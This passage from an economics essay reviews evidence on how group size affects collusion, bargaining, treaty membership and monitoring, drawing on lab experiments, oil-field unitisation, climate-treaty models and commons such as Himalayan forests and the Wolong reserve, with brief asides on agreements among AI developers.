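Suppose each member is able to contribute half the time. If one member of a pair withholds what it knows, the other will have nothing to offer half the time, and the failure will set off a punishment phase. In a group of four, the other members will all have nothing to offer only 12.5 percent of the time, and in a group of ten only 0.2 percent. Shirking is therefore safer in larger groups, but cooperation is also worth more, because a member with nothing to contribute can get help from the others 50 percent of the time in a pair, 87.5 percent in a group of four and 99.8 percent in a group of ten. Growing from two members to four greatly increases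 that support, while growing to ten adds little more and removes nearly all the remaining risk of punishment.

### What competing sellers do

Much of the discussion about how many sellers are too many goes back to a 1973 article by Reinhard Selten, whose title says that "4 are few and 6 are many". The article presents a theoretical model without retaliation, in which firms decide whether to join a binding agreement on quotas. With up to four firms, all of them join, but with six or more, a firm usually does better by staying out while the others restrict their output.

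The limit is lower in laboratory experiments. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004) studied markets of two to five sellers who chose quantities and couldn't communicate. Pairs sometimes colluded, while markets with four or more sellers were usually at least as competitive as the one-round equilibrium. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 participants and found that collusion without communication declines from two sellers to three, and again from three to four.

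Most of these experiments were short, but Friedman, Huck and colleagues let sellers play 1,200 four-second rounds, and markets of two and three sellers gradually became collusive. Sellers learned that rivals quickly matched any increase in output, and also matched cuts. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment in *From Imitation to Collusion* (2015), with six markets of two sellers and six of four. Three of the pairs kept their output at the level that maximised joint profit. None of the four-seller markets did so permanently, and only one came close for a while. The sample is small, but the result suggests that more practice alone won't make four sellers collude.

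Sellers in larger markets also have more to gain by cheating, so these results don't show whether numbers alone make collusion harder. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the effect of numbers from that of incentives. In ordinary markets, pairs produced 2 percent more than the equilibrium amount and groups of four produced 30 percent more. When they adjusted the payoffs so that the incentive to cheat was the same at every size, markets of two, three and four all produced within 2 percent of the equilibrium amount. They conclude that sellers collude more in smaller markets because of incentives, not because coordination is easier.

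That seems too strong, because there was no collusion on average at any of the three adjusted market sizes, which left little for larger numbers to undermine. Martínez-Martínez and Normann also held the incentive to cheat constant, but they used a simpler game in which pairs cooperated more than half the time, and the number of players had a large effect. The effect was weaker in versions of the game where even pairs found it harder to cooperate. Larger numbers probably do make coordination harder, but an experiment can detect this only if its small groups cooperate.

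Sellers collude more when they can punish one rival without hurting the rest. Roux and Thöni (2015), in *Collusion among many firms*, added this option to markets of two, four, six and eight sellers. Collusion increased at every size, and among markets with more than two sellers it increased most in the larger ones. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that communication raised the profits of price-setting firms in groups of every size, and most in medium-sized groups. Pairs have less to gain from communication because they can often collude without it.

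European merger decisions suggest that regulators expect unspoken collusion in very few markets. Davies and Olczak (2008) examined cases in which the European Commission considered whether a merger would make such collusion more likely. The Commission apparently saw a danger only where two firms of fairly similar size would remain. These decisions are evidence of what officials believed, but the firms might have behaved differently.

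Cartels can be much larger when their members talk to each other. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006) reviewed studies of cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found no simple relationship between the number of firms and a cartel's success. Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed quickly and others survived for more than a decade. Large cartels often worked through a trade association, which could collect sales figures and give members a place to settle disputes. The record is biased because a few firms may be able to collude without meeting, leaving no evidence for prosecutors. It also omits large cartels that broke up before anyone noticed them.

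Levenstein and Suslow also found that cheating seldom destroyed cartels. New competitors were a bigger threat, and so was the need to revise the agreement when costs or demand changed. Many price wars that looked like punishment for cheating grew out of disputes over how to divide the market.

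## Reaching an agreement: bargaining costs and who stays out

Negotiating an agreement takes time and money, and usually takes more of both as the number of parties grows. A party can also stay out of the talks and still benefit from whatever the others agree to do. In the simplest model of a treaty, the temptation to do this limits the signatories to three, however many parties would gain from a larger treaty.

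### How bargaining costs rise with numbers

Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, writing an agreement and keeping it going. If every party has to reach a separate agreement with every other, n parties need n(n − 1)/2 negotiations, or 6 for four parties and 45 for ten.

Groups can cut the number of conversations they need. An outside organiser who deals with ten parties one at a time needs ten conversations instead of 45. Twelve parties talking in pairs would need 66. If they form three groups of four and each group sends a delegate to a final meeting, they need 21, with 18 inside the groups and 3 between the delegates. Olson similarly thought that a large group could organise itself as a federation of small ones. But somebody has to pay the organiser, and a group may reject what its delegate has agreed.

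An organiser also doesn't change how many parties can reject a proposal. Suppose each party has a 90 percent chance of accepting it, independently of the others. If everyone must consent, the proposal passes 66 percent of the time with four parties and 35 percent with ten.

Like the price-fixing firms in the first section, a party whose consent is essential can hold out, which means refusing to sign until the others offer more. If a joint project is worth 100 in total, two parties can each get the half they demand, but ten parties that each demand half are asking for 500. Private information makes this worse, because a party that says it would lose from the deal may be bluffing, and the others often can't check. Even two parties can fail to agree for this reason.

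### Bargain with everyone, or outvote a few?

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining is free and everybody's rights are clear, the parties will agree on the efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. Suppose a factory's smoke costs a laundry 100, and a filter would cost 60. The factory buys the filter if the laundry has a right to clean air, and the laundry pays for it if the factory has a right to pollute. Economists later named this idea the Coase theorem, and *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) ranks it among the most influential and controversial in post-war economics.

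Coase didn't think bargaining was actually free, especially when smoke harms many people. If a hundred households each lose 1 from the smoke, the filter is still worth buying at 60. But if it costs 0.50 to bring each household into the deal, the filter and the negotiations together cost 110, and the households are better off putting up with the smoke. Coase accepted that government regulation might work better in such cases.

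In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered the related problem of how many members should have to agree before a group acts. Requiring more members to agree means that decisions take more time and effort, but it makes harm to outvoted members less likely. The best rule minimizes the sum of the effort and the expected harm. Suppose that in a group of ten, getting k members to agree takes k(k − 1)/2 units of effort, and the expected harm to the rest is (10 − k)² in the same units. The sum is 81 if any one member can decide for the group, 45 if all ten must agree, and lowest, at 30, if seven must agree. If being outvoted did four times as much harm, the best number would be nine.

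When each member has a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposal, a rule that requires seven of ten members to agree passes it 99 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent under unanimity. But a majority can bind a minority only if all members are subject to some authority. Firms may have a legislature that gives a majority this power, but states seldom have a comparable authority over them.

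### Why oil firms failed to agree

American oil fields provide unusually good evidence on these costs. An oil field often lies under land that many people own, and several firms drill into it. Oil flows underground towards whichever well pumps fastest, and the law gives it to the firm that brings it up, so each firm has a reason to drill quickly. As a result, firms waste money on surplus wells and reduce the underground pressure, which leaves much of the oil trapped. They can avoid this by unitising the field, which means that one firm runs it and all of them share the net revenue. A trade journal estimated in the 1940s that unitising early could recover two to five times as much oil from some types of field as unrestrained drilling would.

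Even so, most negotiations failed. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) compared three states with different rules. The last two columns show the percentage of each state's oil that came from fully unitised fields.

| State | Consent required | When firms usually negotiated | 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | A majority | Before drilling | 58% | 82% |
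| Oklahoma | 63% by acreage, from 1951 | After developing the field | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | Everyone | After developing the field | 0% | 20% |

Before anybody drills an oil field, the plots look much alike, so firms can divide the revenue by acreage and concentrate on the gain from working together. Once they have drilled, each firm knows more about its own plot than the others do, and they have to fix their shares permanently using estimates that nobody can verify. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. A firm that believes the sharing formula undervalues its plot has good reason to wait for better data. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expected people to agree more easily on rules before they know whom the rules will favour.

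A companion article, *Oil field unitization* (Wiggins and Libecap, 1985), identified these differences in information as the main reason for failure. Wyoming's older fields support that view. These fields were also on federal land, but firms had drilled there before they began to negotiate, and their talks dragged on and often collapsed, as in Texas. Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, went without a unit agreement from 1917 to 1939.

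The consent rule also mattered. Libecap and Wiggins estimate that, after controlling for field size and depletion, Oklahoma's rules raised its unitised share above that of Texas by 37 percentage points on average, though by only 14 points in 1975. In a sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, about half had less than full approval, so under Texas's unanimity rule a single refusal could have blocked unitisation. Part of the gap may have a different cause, because Texas had more small producers, who used their political influence to keep that rule.

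When a few owners refused to join, Texan firms often settled for several smaller units. The Slaughter field ended up with 28. To stop oil from crossing the boundaries between units, the firms drilled 427 extra wells for about $156 million. Dividing a group into subgroups makes bargaining easier, but here it left the subgroups working against each other.

### How many oil firms were too many?

An earlier article, *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984), offers more direct evidence on the effect of the number of firms. It covers attempts in the 1920s and 1930s to limit output on five large fields. The table gives the number of firms early in each field's life and the number of equal-sized firms that would make ownership just as concentrated.

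| Field | Firms | Equivalent number of equal-sized firms | Private agreement to limit output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 6 | 1.9 | Within two months, and it held |
| Oklahoma City | 10 | 5.0 | Within a month, but the state took over within a year |
| Hendrick | 18 | 10.0 | None |
| Seminole | 27 | 14.0 | None |
| East Texas | 147 | 64.6 | None |

Firms at Hendrick and Seminole complied once the state imposed production limits, but at East Texas the state couldn't enforce its limits until troops occupied the field. Five cases are too few to establish a precise threshold for group size, but drilling costs and the size of the field don't explain the pattern.

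Concentration seems to have mattered more than the number of firms. The Yates field went from 6 firms to 20 within a year, and its agreement survived because a few large firms still owned most of the wells. A firm that owns a third of a field bears about a third of the damage it does by pumping too fast, while a firm with one well bears almost none. In the Oklahoma City field, published reports named 16 firms that challenged or broke the production limits between 1930 and 1932. Of these, 14 had five wells or fewer, and none was among the ten largest firms.

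Large firms could win over small ones by offering concessions, but these made the agreements worse. Small firms preferred quotas per well to quotas per acre, because they could then get a bigger quota by drilling more wells. In East Texas, this kind of rule contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells at a cost of $26,000 each, or about $600 million in total.

The two sets of evidence suggest that the number of firms and a lack of information are separate obstacles to agreement. Firms can agree to limit output without knowing what each plot is worth, and those in concentrated fields managed to do so. Unitisation requires that knowledge, and even the six firms at Yates chose a limit on output instead. By 1947 firms had fully unitised only 12 of about 3,000 American fields. The Yates firms eventually asked Texas to enforce their agreement because they feared antitrust prosecution,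 not because the agreement was failing. AI developers negotiating with each other may also have to consider that risk.

### Why a party may skip a free negotiation

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that Coase's argument for an efficient outcome assumes everyone is already taking part in the bargaining. If participation is voluntary, each party first decides whether to join, and only those who join can bargain. This is true even if bargaining costs nothing, nobody has private information and courts enforce every contract.

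The five neighbours from the first section show the difficulty. If a project costs 10 and gives each of them 4, any three who meet will buy it and split the cost, but two won't. A neighbour therefore gains from attending only if exactly two others attend. If three or more others come, the neighbour does better to stay at home and get the project for free.

If three particular neighbours expect to be the ones who attend, the project goes ahead. But if nothing distinguishes the neighbours, each attends with the same probability. In the best equilibrium of this kind, that probability is 27 percent, and enough people attend only 13 percent of the time. A group of ten succeeds 6 percent of the time, while a group of three always succeeds because each neighbour knows that nobody else can take their place.

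Dixit and Olson found outcomes that ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient equilibrium. In the example, too, if attending costs each of the five neighbours as little as 0.04, a hundredth of what the project is worth to them, nobody attends in the only equilibrium where they all behave alike.

Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, also find a sharp change when a third party joins: in their model of contract negotiations, two parties always reach an efficient outcome, but when there are more than two and participation is voluntary, every equilibrium that meets their consistency requirement is inefficient in some situations. Enforceable contracts therefore solve only part of the problem, since a court can't hold a firm to a contract it never signed. Firms that may lawfully cooperate can at least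 have a court enforce the agreements they do sign, while states need agreements that enforce themselves, as Barrett (1998) notes in *A Theory of International Cooperation*.

### Why only three sign a treaty

In the early 1990s, Scott Barrett, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco used similar reasoning to work out how many countries would sign an environmental treaty. They took their test from research on cartels, under which a coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

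Suppose N countries each choose an effort q, such as how far to cut pollution. Every country's benefit equals the total effort Q, and each bears a cost of q²/2 for its own effort. An outsider adds effort until one more unit costs as much as the 1 that it brings to that country, so it sets q = 1. The k signatories count the benefit to all of them, so each sets q = k. Total effort is then k² + N − k, and each signatory gets

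N − k + k²/2

If one signatory leaves, the other k − 1 reduce their efforts to k − 1 each, and the leaver sets q = 1. The leaver gets

(k − 1)² + N − k + 1/2

Staying is at least as good as leaving if k²/2 ≥ (k − 1)² + 1/2, which simplifies to

k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0

The left side equals (k − 1)(k − 3), so the condition holds only for k between 1 and 3. With ten countries, each gets 9.5 without a treaty, and the possible treaties look like this:

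| Signatories | Effort of each | Total effort | Each signatory gets | It would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

The limit of three applies whatever the number of countries, N, but a treaty of three captures a smaller share of the possible gain from cooperating as N grows. The share is 100 percent with three countries, 45 percent with five, 12 percent with ten, and about 0.1 percent with a hundred.

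Other versions of the model give similar numbers. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this research and reports that typically two or three countries sign, and at most four when benefits and costs are quadratic. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) explains that free riding becomes even more tempting if outsiders respond to the treaty by polluting more.

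### The assumptions behind the small number

Much of the pessimism comes from what a country expects to happen after it leaves. In the model, the remaining members stay together and reduce their efforts only slightly. If they instead abandoned the treaty, a country that left a treaty of ten would get 9.5 instead of the 50 it gets by staying, so all ten would stay. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the "small stable coalitions" of one school with the "grand stable coalition" of another. The schools differ largely over how the remaining members would respond.

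Both expectations look extreme. Grabisch and colleagues describe an intermediate approach in which a country considers all the further departures that its own would trigger. In the example with ten countries, this makes a treaty of eight stable. Each member gets 34. If one left, two more would follow before the treaty settled at five members, and the first to leave would end up with 29.5. The same costs and benefits can therefore lead to a prediction of three, eight or ten signatories, depending on which expectation countries hold.

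The model also assumes that signatories do whatever is best for them jointly, so each new member commits all of them to more effort. A less ambitious treaty can attract more members and achieve more. If signatories in the example make only half the effort that would be best for them jointly, six of the ten sign instead of three. Total effort rises from 16 to 22, and each signatory gets 17.5 instead of 11.5.

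Barrett studied a simpler choice in which each country either contributes or doesn't. Contributing costs c and gives every country a benefit of d. A treaty is worth carrying out only if the number of signatories exceeds c/d, and the stable treaty is the smallest that meets this condition, because it would collapse if one member left. If c is 4 and d is 3, only two countries sign. If c is 149 and d is 1, 150 countries sign, but each gains only 1 after subtracting its cost of 149. In this model, very large treaties are stable only when they achieve little.

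Barrett's limit still holds when the game is repeated. The threat of permanent retaliation can keep a large group contributing, as the previous section showed, but negotiators who can meet again may prefer to forgive. Suppose again that c is 4 and d is 3, and that a country that has cheated offers to make amends by contributing alone for a period. With two countries, the victim gets 3 if it accepts and withholds its own contribution, and only 2 if it resumes full cooperation at once, so it will carry out the punishment. With three countries, each victim gets 3 by punishing and 5 by forgiving. A potential cheat can foresee that the victims will forgive, so it has little to fear.

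Real countries also differ from one another. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) proves that in its model at most two countries cooperate if they are unequal, while three might if they are identical. An agreement among three is also fragile in the basic model, because each member would do equally well by leaving. However, *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies treaty theory to space debris, cites research in which differences in costs and benefits allow treaties with more members.

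Payments between countries can help when some have more to gain than others. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, reports simulations of climate treaties among twelve regions of the world. Without payments, no treaty open to everyone was stable. When members shared the gains in proportion to their emissions, a treaty between the United States, China, the energy exporters and central and eastern Europe was stable, and it captured 36 percent of the possible gain. With equal shares, a treaty between China, India and central and eastern Europe captured 13 percent. The climate estimates are old and rough, but the comparison shows that what a treaty achieves can depend greatly on who signs and how they divide the gains.

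Payments alone don't always work. In the example with ten identical countries, if three signatories each gave 0.5 to pay a fourth to join, all four would be at least as well off as before. But once the fourth had joined, any of the original three would gain even more by leaving, so the payment makes sense only if they have committed to staying.

### Penalties for staying out

A treaty can attract more members by penalizing countries that stay out. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, modest tariffs sustained a large club, but almost no countries cooperated without a penalty.

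In the basic treaty model, the penalty on outsiders must be at least (k² − 4k + 3)/2 to keep k signatories together, which is 1.5 for four signatories, 4 for five and 31.5 for ten. The penalty grows this fast because each new member makes the treaty more ambitious and free riding more profitable. A small club may be unable to impose much of a penalty, since outsiders can trade with each other instead. Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. A moderate tariff can benefit a large importer, which makes it more believable than a threat to pollute more, but outsiders may retaliate with their own tariffs.

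Grabisch and colleagues find that charging members a fee to leave can also enlarge a stable coalition. But the fee does not affect a country that never joins, and it may discourage a country from joining if it is unsure whether it will want to stay.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the main example of a treaty that restricts trade with outsiders. Nearly every country has joined it. Barrett credits the trade restrictions with deterring free riders, but also points out that the ozone problem was comparatively easy, because protecting the ozone layer was worth so much to rich countries, and cost so little, that each would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if nobody else did. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries outside it. Its success is good evidence that trade measures can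 widen participation, but weaker evidence that they would work where each country's costs are high.

A long list of signatories doesn't prove that a treaty has changed anything. About 150 countries signed the 1992 conventions on climate and biodiversity, and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization asked whether these agreements achieved full cooperation or merely recorded what the countries would have done anyway.

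### Minimum-entry rules

Many treaties take effect only after enough countries have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. A rule like this protects early signatories from bearing the cost alone.

A rule that the treaty takes effect only when all ten countries have signed can also, in principle, remove free riding entirely. A country that refuses gets 9.5 instead of 50, so everyone signs. But if one country refuses anyway, the other nine would get 41.5 each by going ahead without it and only 9.5 by keeping to the rule. The country that refused would get 81.5 if they went ahead, so the rule won't deter a country that expects the others to go ahead without it. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than their rules require, and concludes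 that such rules usually help countries to coordinate but do little to stop free riding.

### Starting small and admitting more later

Treaty members can also control who joins. In the climate simulations that Finus describes, no treaty without payments between members was stable if anyone could join, but some became stable when existing members could vote to keep newcomers out. A newcomer that gains from a treaty can raise the burden on the others until one of them leaves. The results were better still when like-minded regions could form several separate treaties. Finus mentions NATO, the European Union and the World Trade Organization as agreements that control entry and reserve most of their benefits for members.

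The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that it is better to begin with the few states keenest to cooperate and admit others once they will accept the same terms. Reluctant states that join at the start can weaken the rules for everybody. The oil firms' costly concessions to small producers illustrate this danger. The weakest-effort experiments described earlier also give some support to growing slowly, although only some of the slow-growing groups kept effort high.

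But starting small can encourage others to wait. Barrett shows that if countries decide one after another whether to sign, the first to choose all stay out and leave the last few to form the treaty. Moving early therefore helps a country that can commit to staying out. In the basic model, a country outside a three-member treaty gets 15.5 and would get only 14 by joining, so it has no reason to join later.

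Founders of an agreement are more likely to attract newcomers if members get something that outsiders don't, such as access to a market or shared technology. Starting with few members is also riskier when a single outsider can undo their work. This is one reason it matters which AI developers have not signed the White House accord.

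## Monitoring and punishment: who watches and who pays

When a group makes an agreement, somebody has to check whether members are keeping it and punish those who aren't. Both jobs are themselves collective goods, as Taylor pointed out about punishment, and economists call free riding on them second-order free riding. Members of a larger group see less of one another, which makes monitoring harder, but they can split the fixed cost of a guard or an auditor among more people.

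### Why members leave punishment to others

In the public-goods game with an MPCR of 0.4, suppose one member can spend 3 tokens on a punishment that makes a free rider give 5 more tokens. Each member gets 2 back, so the punisher loses 1 token overall. In a group of four, the three members other than the free rider together gain 6 tokens from the 3 spent. In a group of ten, the nine others gain 18. The larger group gains more from the punishment, but the punisher still loses 1 token. If the good is rival and the MPCR falls to 0.16 in the group of ten, the punisher loses 2.2 tokens instead. Threatening people who fail to punish doesn't help much, since somebody has to spend tokens to carry out that threat too.

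Groups can avoid this problem by paying someone to monitor members, or by making sure members gain personally from catching offenders. Some people also punish free riders at a loss to themselves, even when they will never meet them again.

### Splitting the wages of a guard

Suppose n households share a forest, and each loses 40 a year to illegal cutting if nobody protects it. A guard costs 120 a year, which the households split equally. The more households there are, the less the guard sees of each, so the guard prevents only a fraction 1 − n/50 of the loss. Hiring the guard then brings each household a net gain of

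40(1 − n/50) − 120/n

| Households (n) | Each pays | Loss prevented | Value to each household | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 96% | 38.4 | −21.6 |
| 4 | 30 | 92% | 36.8 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 15 | 84% | 33.6 | 18.6 |
| 12 | 10 | 76% | 30.4 | 20.4 |
| 20 | 6 | 60% | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| 30 | 4 | 40% | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0% | 0 | −2.4 |

Very small groups can't afford the guard, very large ones get little protection for their money, and a group of about 12 does best. In general, the best size is √(Wm/v), where W is the guard's wage, m is the number of households at which the guard becomes useless, and v is each household's loss without protection. The best size therefore rises with the guard's wage and falls with the value of the forest. If each household stood to lose 160 instead of 40, the best size would be about six. The same arithmetic would apply if several AI developers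 jointly paid an auditor.

The decline above 12 households happens only because the village still has only one guard. A village of 24 with two guards, each watching 12 households, does exactly as well as a village of 12. But it has to collect twice as much in wages, and every household would rather the others paid. Even in the village of 12, a household that refuses to pay saves 10 and keeps its protection as long as its neighbours cover the difference.

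Small groups may not need a guard. For example, two households that walk past each other's woodland every day will notice a fresh stump without any extra effort.

### Commons that have lasted for centuries

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that groups can police themselves. She studied shared resources that overuse can ruin, such as pastures, forests and irrigation canals. Her long-lived cases, which include mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, had survived for 100 to 1,000 years. In all of them, the users did much of the monitoring themselves.

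Irrigators who take turns with the water can monitor each other with almost no extra effort. A farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the water longer, and the next farmer would like to start early. Both come to the changeover to protect their own share, and each one's presence deters the other from taking extra time. Ostrom calls this kind of monitoring a by-product of their wish to use their turns fully. Adding farmers to the rota doesn't add to anyone's work, because each still watches only the farmers before and after them in the order. In some systems, a person who catches a rule-breaker also gains status, while the rule-breaker loses it.

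Ostrom drew a set of design principles from these cases. One is that monitors should be users of the resource or answer to them. Another is that penalties should be graduated according to the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. A small fine for a first offence probably causes less ill feeling than expulsion, which makes members more willing to impose it. Larger systems were also organised in layers, with small units inside bigger ones.

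These cases are good evidence of how self-policing works, but they can't show how often groups of different sizes manage it. Ostrom's team chose them from thousands in the literature because researchers had done long fieldwork and recorded the rules, the users' behaviour and the results. The book does include failures, among them fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka. Still, Agrawal notes in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability* that research on commons has relied mainly on separate case studies of successful commons.

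### Himalayan villages and their guards

In *Group Size and Collective Action*, an early version of their 2001 article, Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal compared 21 villages of different sizes in the Indian Himalayas that monitor their community forests collectively. Medium-sized villages were much more successful at providing monitoring than small or large ones, contrary to Olson's claim.

Agrawal and Goyal explain this partly by the fact that guards are "lumpy", because a village can't hire a tenth of a guard. They report the pattern first and then offer a model to explain it, so the same villages aren't an independent test of the model. Twenty-one villages is also a small sample to divide into three size groups. And they measure how much monitoring a village provides, not the state of its forest, so a small village with no guard may be failing or may not need one.

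Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, object that this research plots collective action against group size without controlling for other factors. They also list studies with conflicting results. For example, a forest study from the Indian Himalayas found that larger groups did better, while one from Nepal found no significant effect.

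Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom reviewed the forest research in 2004 and gave several reasons for the disagreement. Researchers define group size differently, local rules can compensate for a group being too small or too large, and the effect of size may not be linear. In the guard example, someone who studied villages of 4 to 12 households would conclude that size helps, while someone who studied those of 12 to 50 would conclude that it hurts. Poteete and Ostrom also suggested that size may result from success, since a group that manages its forest well may keep its members or attract more.

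The best group size for managing one resource may not be the best for a village that manages several. FAO's *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity* describes Robert Wade's study of irrigation in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where farmers organised by village rather than by the outlet that supplied their water. Wade thought this worked partly because villagers already had social ties, and partly because the village could manage water and grazing together, spreading the cost of organising over both.

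### Household groups in a panda reserve

Yang and colleagues had much better data than earlier researchers. They worked in the Wolong Nature Reserve in China's Sichuan province, home to about a tenth of the world's wild giant pandas and about 4,900 people. In 2001 the reserve began paying local households to watch for illegal logging. Officials had wanted to assign every household its own parcel of forest, but marking out so many small parcels proved too difficult, so they divided the forest along natural boundaries such as rivers and ridges and assigned each parcel to a group of 1 to 16 households.

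If inspectors find illegal logging in a parcel, every household in the group loses part of its payment, unless the group has reported the culprit. Each group decides how often to patrol and whether to punish members who don't turn up.

Yang and colleagues surveyed 156 households and found that effort per household was highest, at 9.2 working days a year, in groups of eight or nine households. Larger groups had larger parcels, so effort per household is also a rough guide to effort per hectare. Satellite maps of 151 parcels showed that forest cover also rose most in parcels with nine households, by 15.8 percentage points between 2001 and 2007.

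The forest recovered under groups of every size, however. The estimates imply a gain of about 9 points for a household on its own and 11 points for a group of 16. The data do show a peak, but it is broad, since groups of 6 to 12 households all come within about a point of the best. Yang and colleagues also left out one parcel where tourist development had replaced forest. This was reasonable, but the parcel belonged to a group of nine, the size with the best result.

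A second survey, of 113 households in groups of 2 to 16, tested for the two opposing effects of size. Households in larger groups were more likely to do no monitoring at all. But larger groups were also more likely to punish members who did none, by docking their pay or telling them off, and free riding was less common in groups that did this. One villager explained that a shirker might hear complaints from nine households in a group of ten, but from only one in a pair.

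By these estimates, the extra punishment in larger groups cancels a little over a third of the extra free riding. So free riding still increases with size, which doesn't explain why effort rose until groups reached eight or nine households. Yang and colleagues suggest that the balance between the two effects shifts as groups grow. They may well be right, but their test can't detect such a shift because it holds the strength of each effect constant across group sizes.

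Households with a local leader in the family did 54 percent less monitoring than others, apparently because people were afraid to cut trees in those households' parcels. One resident said that such families knew more and had more power, and that others often needed their help.

### Punishment in groups of five and ten

In a laboratory, researchers can vary group size separately from how much members see of each other, which is hard to do in villages. Carpenter (2007), in *Punishing free-riders*, had 735 students play ten rounds of the public-goods game in groups of 5 or 10, with new partners each round. After each round, they could pay to punish others. Each penalty point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round, and each additional point given to the same person cost more. Depending on the session, students could see and punish all the other members of their group, half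 of them, just one, or nobody.

The table gives the percentage of tokens that a typical student gave, as implied by Carpenter's estimates:

| Students could punish | 5 members, MPCR 0.375 | 10 members, MPCR 0.375 | 5 members, MPCR 0.75 | 10 members, MPCR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% | 58% | 50% | 70% |
| One other member | 27% | 59% | 48% | 63% |
| Half of the others | 38% | 100% | 66% | 88% |
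| All of the others | 43% | 100% | 65% | 86% |

Groups of ten gave more than groups of five in every row. A larger total return doesn't fully explain this. A token brings the group 3.75 in total both for ten members with the low MPCR and for five with the high one. With no punishment, the group of ten gave only slightly more, 58 percent against 50. Once students could punish at least half of the others, the typical member of the larger group gave everything. (Average giving was lower, and approached 100 percent only toward the end.)

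Group size mattered less than what members could see. Students who could punish half of the others did about as well as those who could punish everyone, but those who could punish only one did no better than those who couldn't punish at all. Free riders reacted less to a penalty from a single person, and Carpenter thinks some of them gave less out of spite. This contrasts with the irrigators, who also watch only one or two neighbours. The irrigators gain water by catching a cheat and will meet the same neighbour again, while Carpenter's students gained almost nothing from catching one and changed groups every round.

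The students did free ride on punishment to some extent. After allowing for how much free riding they saw, those in groups of ten spent about 2.5 units less on punishing than those in groups of five, a large difference given an average of 2.81. Carpenter argues that having more punishers more than made up for this. The figures don't entirely support him, because a free rider in a group of ten received slightly less punishment in total (about one point less). Even after Carpenter accounted for punishment, students in larger groups raised their contributions more from round to round, perhaps because they had more people to imitate.

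The whole table has too few independent groups, as noted earlier for the results without punishment, so the gap between 86 and 88 percent means little. The failure of one-to-one punishment is more convincing, since it appears in all four columns. In a model of teamwork by Carpenter and others, monitoring likewise depends on some members being willing to punish even when it leaves them worse off, and doesn't require a small group.

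### Was it really the size?

Carpenter set the size of each group, but in the field, size usually varies with other things. A village with more people tends to have more money, a bigger forest and more outsiders who want the timber, and any of these could affect whether it hires a guard. The forest's value is a particular problem because it changes the best group size. If one village's trees are worth four times another's, the two may do best with 6 and 12 households, and a single curve for both villages won't fit either one.

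Wolong comes closer to an experiment, since households couldn't choose their group or their parcel. But officials gave distant parcels to larger groups and paid them slightly more. Yang and colleagues found that distance and pay each had a linear relationship with effort, and argue that neither could therefore have produced a curve with a peak. They are right, but a linear effect can still change the group size at which effort peaks, and the working days they counted include the walk to the forest. It is safer to conclude that mid-sized groups did well than that groups of nine do better than groups of six.

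People also change the size of their groups when it doesn't suit them. Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* describes research on hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that managed forests and pastures in common. Between the 13th and 19th centuries, the region's population more than doubled, but the average community stayed about the same size because those that grew too large split up. If failing groups divide, the large groups left to study will be the ones that coped, so comparing them with smaller groups will understate the damage that size can do.

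In 2005 the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia on the mainland, which shrank the group of users without changing much else. Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found in a 2011 study that contributors elsewhere, who could still edit but had lost most of their readers, cut their contributions by about 43 percent. This is some of the strongest field evidence that a larger audience can encourage people to contribute. But Wikipedia is a non-rival good that nobody has to guard, so the finding has little bearing on forests.

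The evidence therefore supports a middle-sized optimum for groups that need to pay for monitoring, but it doesn't identify a particular number. It also gives no reason to think that small groups are at a disadvantage when their members have a lot at stake. The pair of households in the guard example did badly because 60 was too much to pay to protect 40. If each had 4,000 to lose, they would pay the guard, and the best size would be one or two.

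## Models of the AI race: what happens as developers are added

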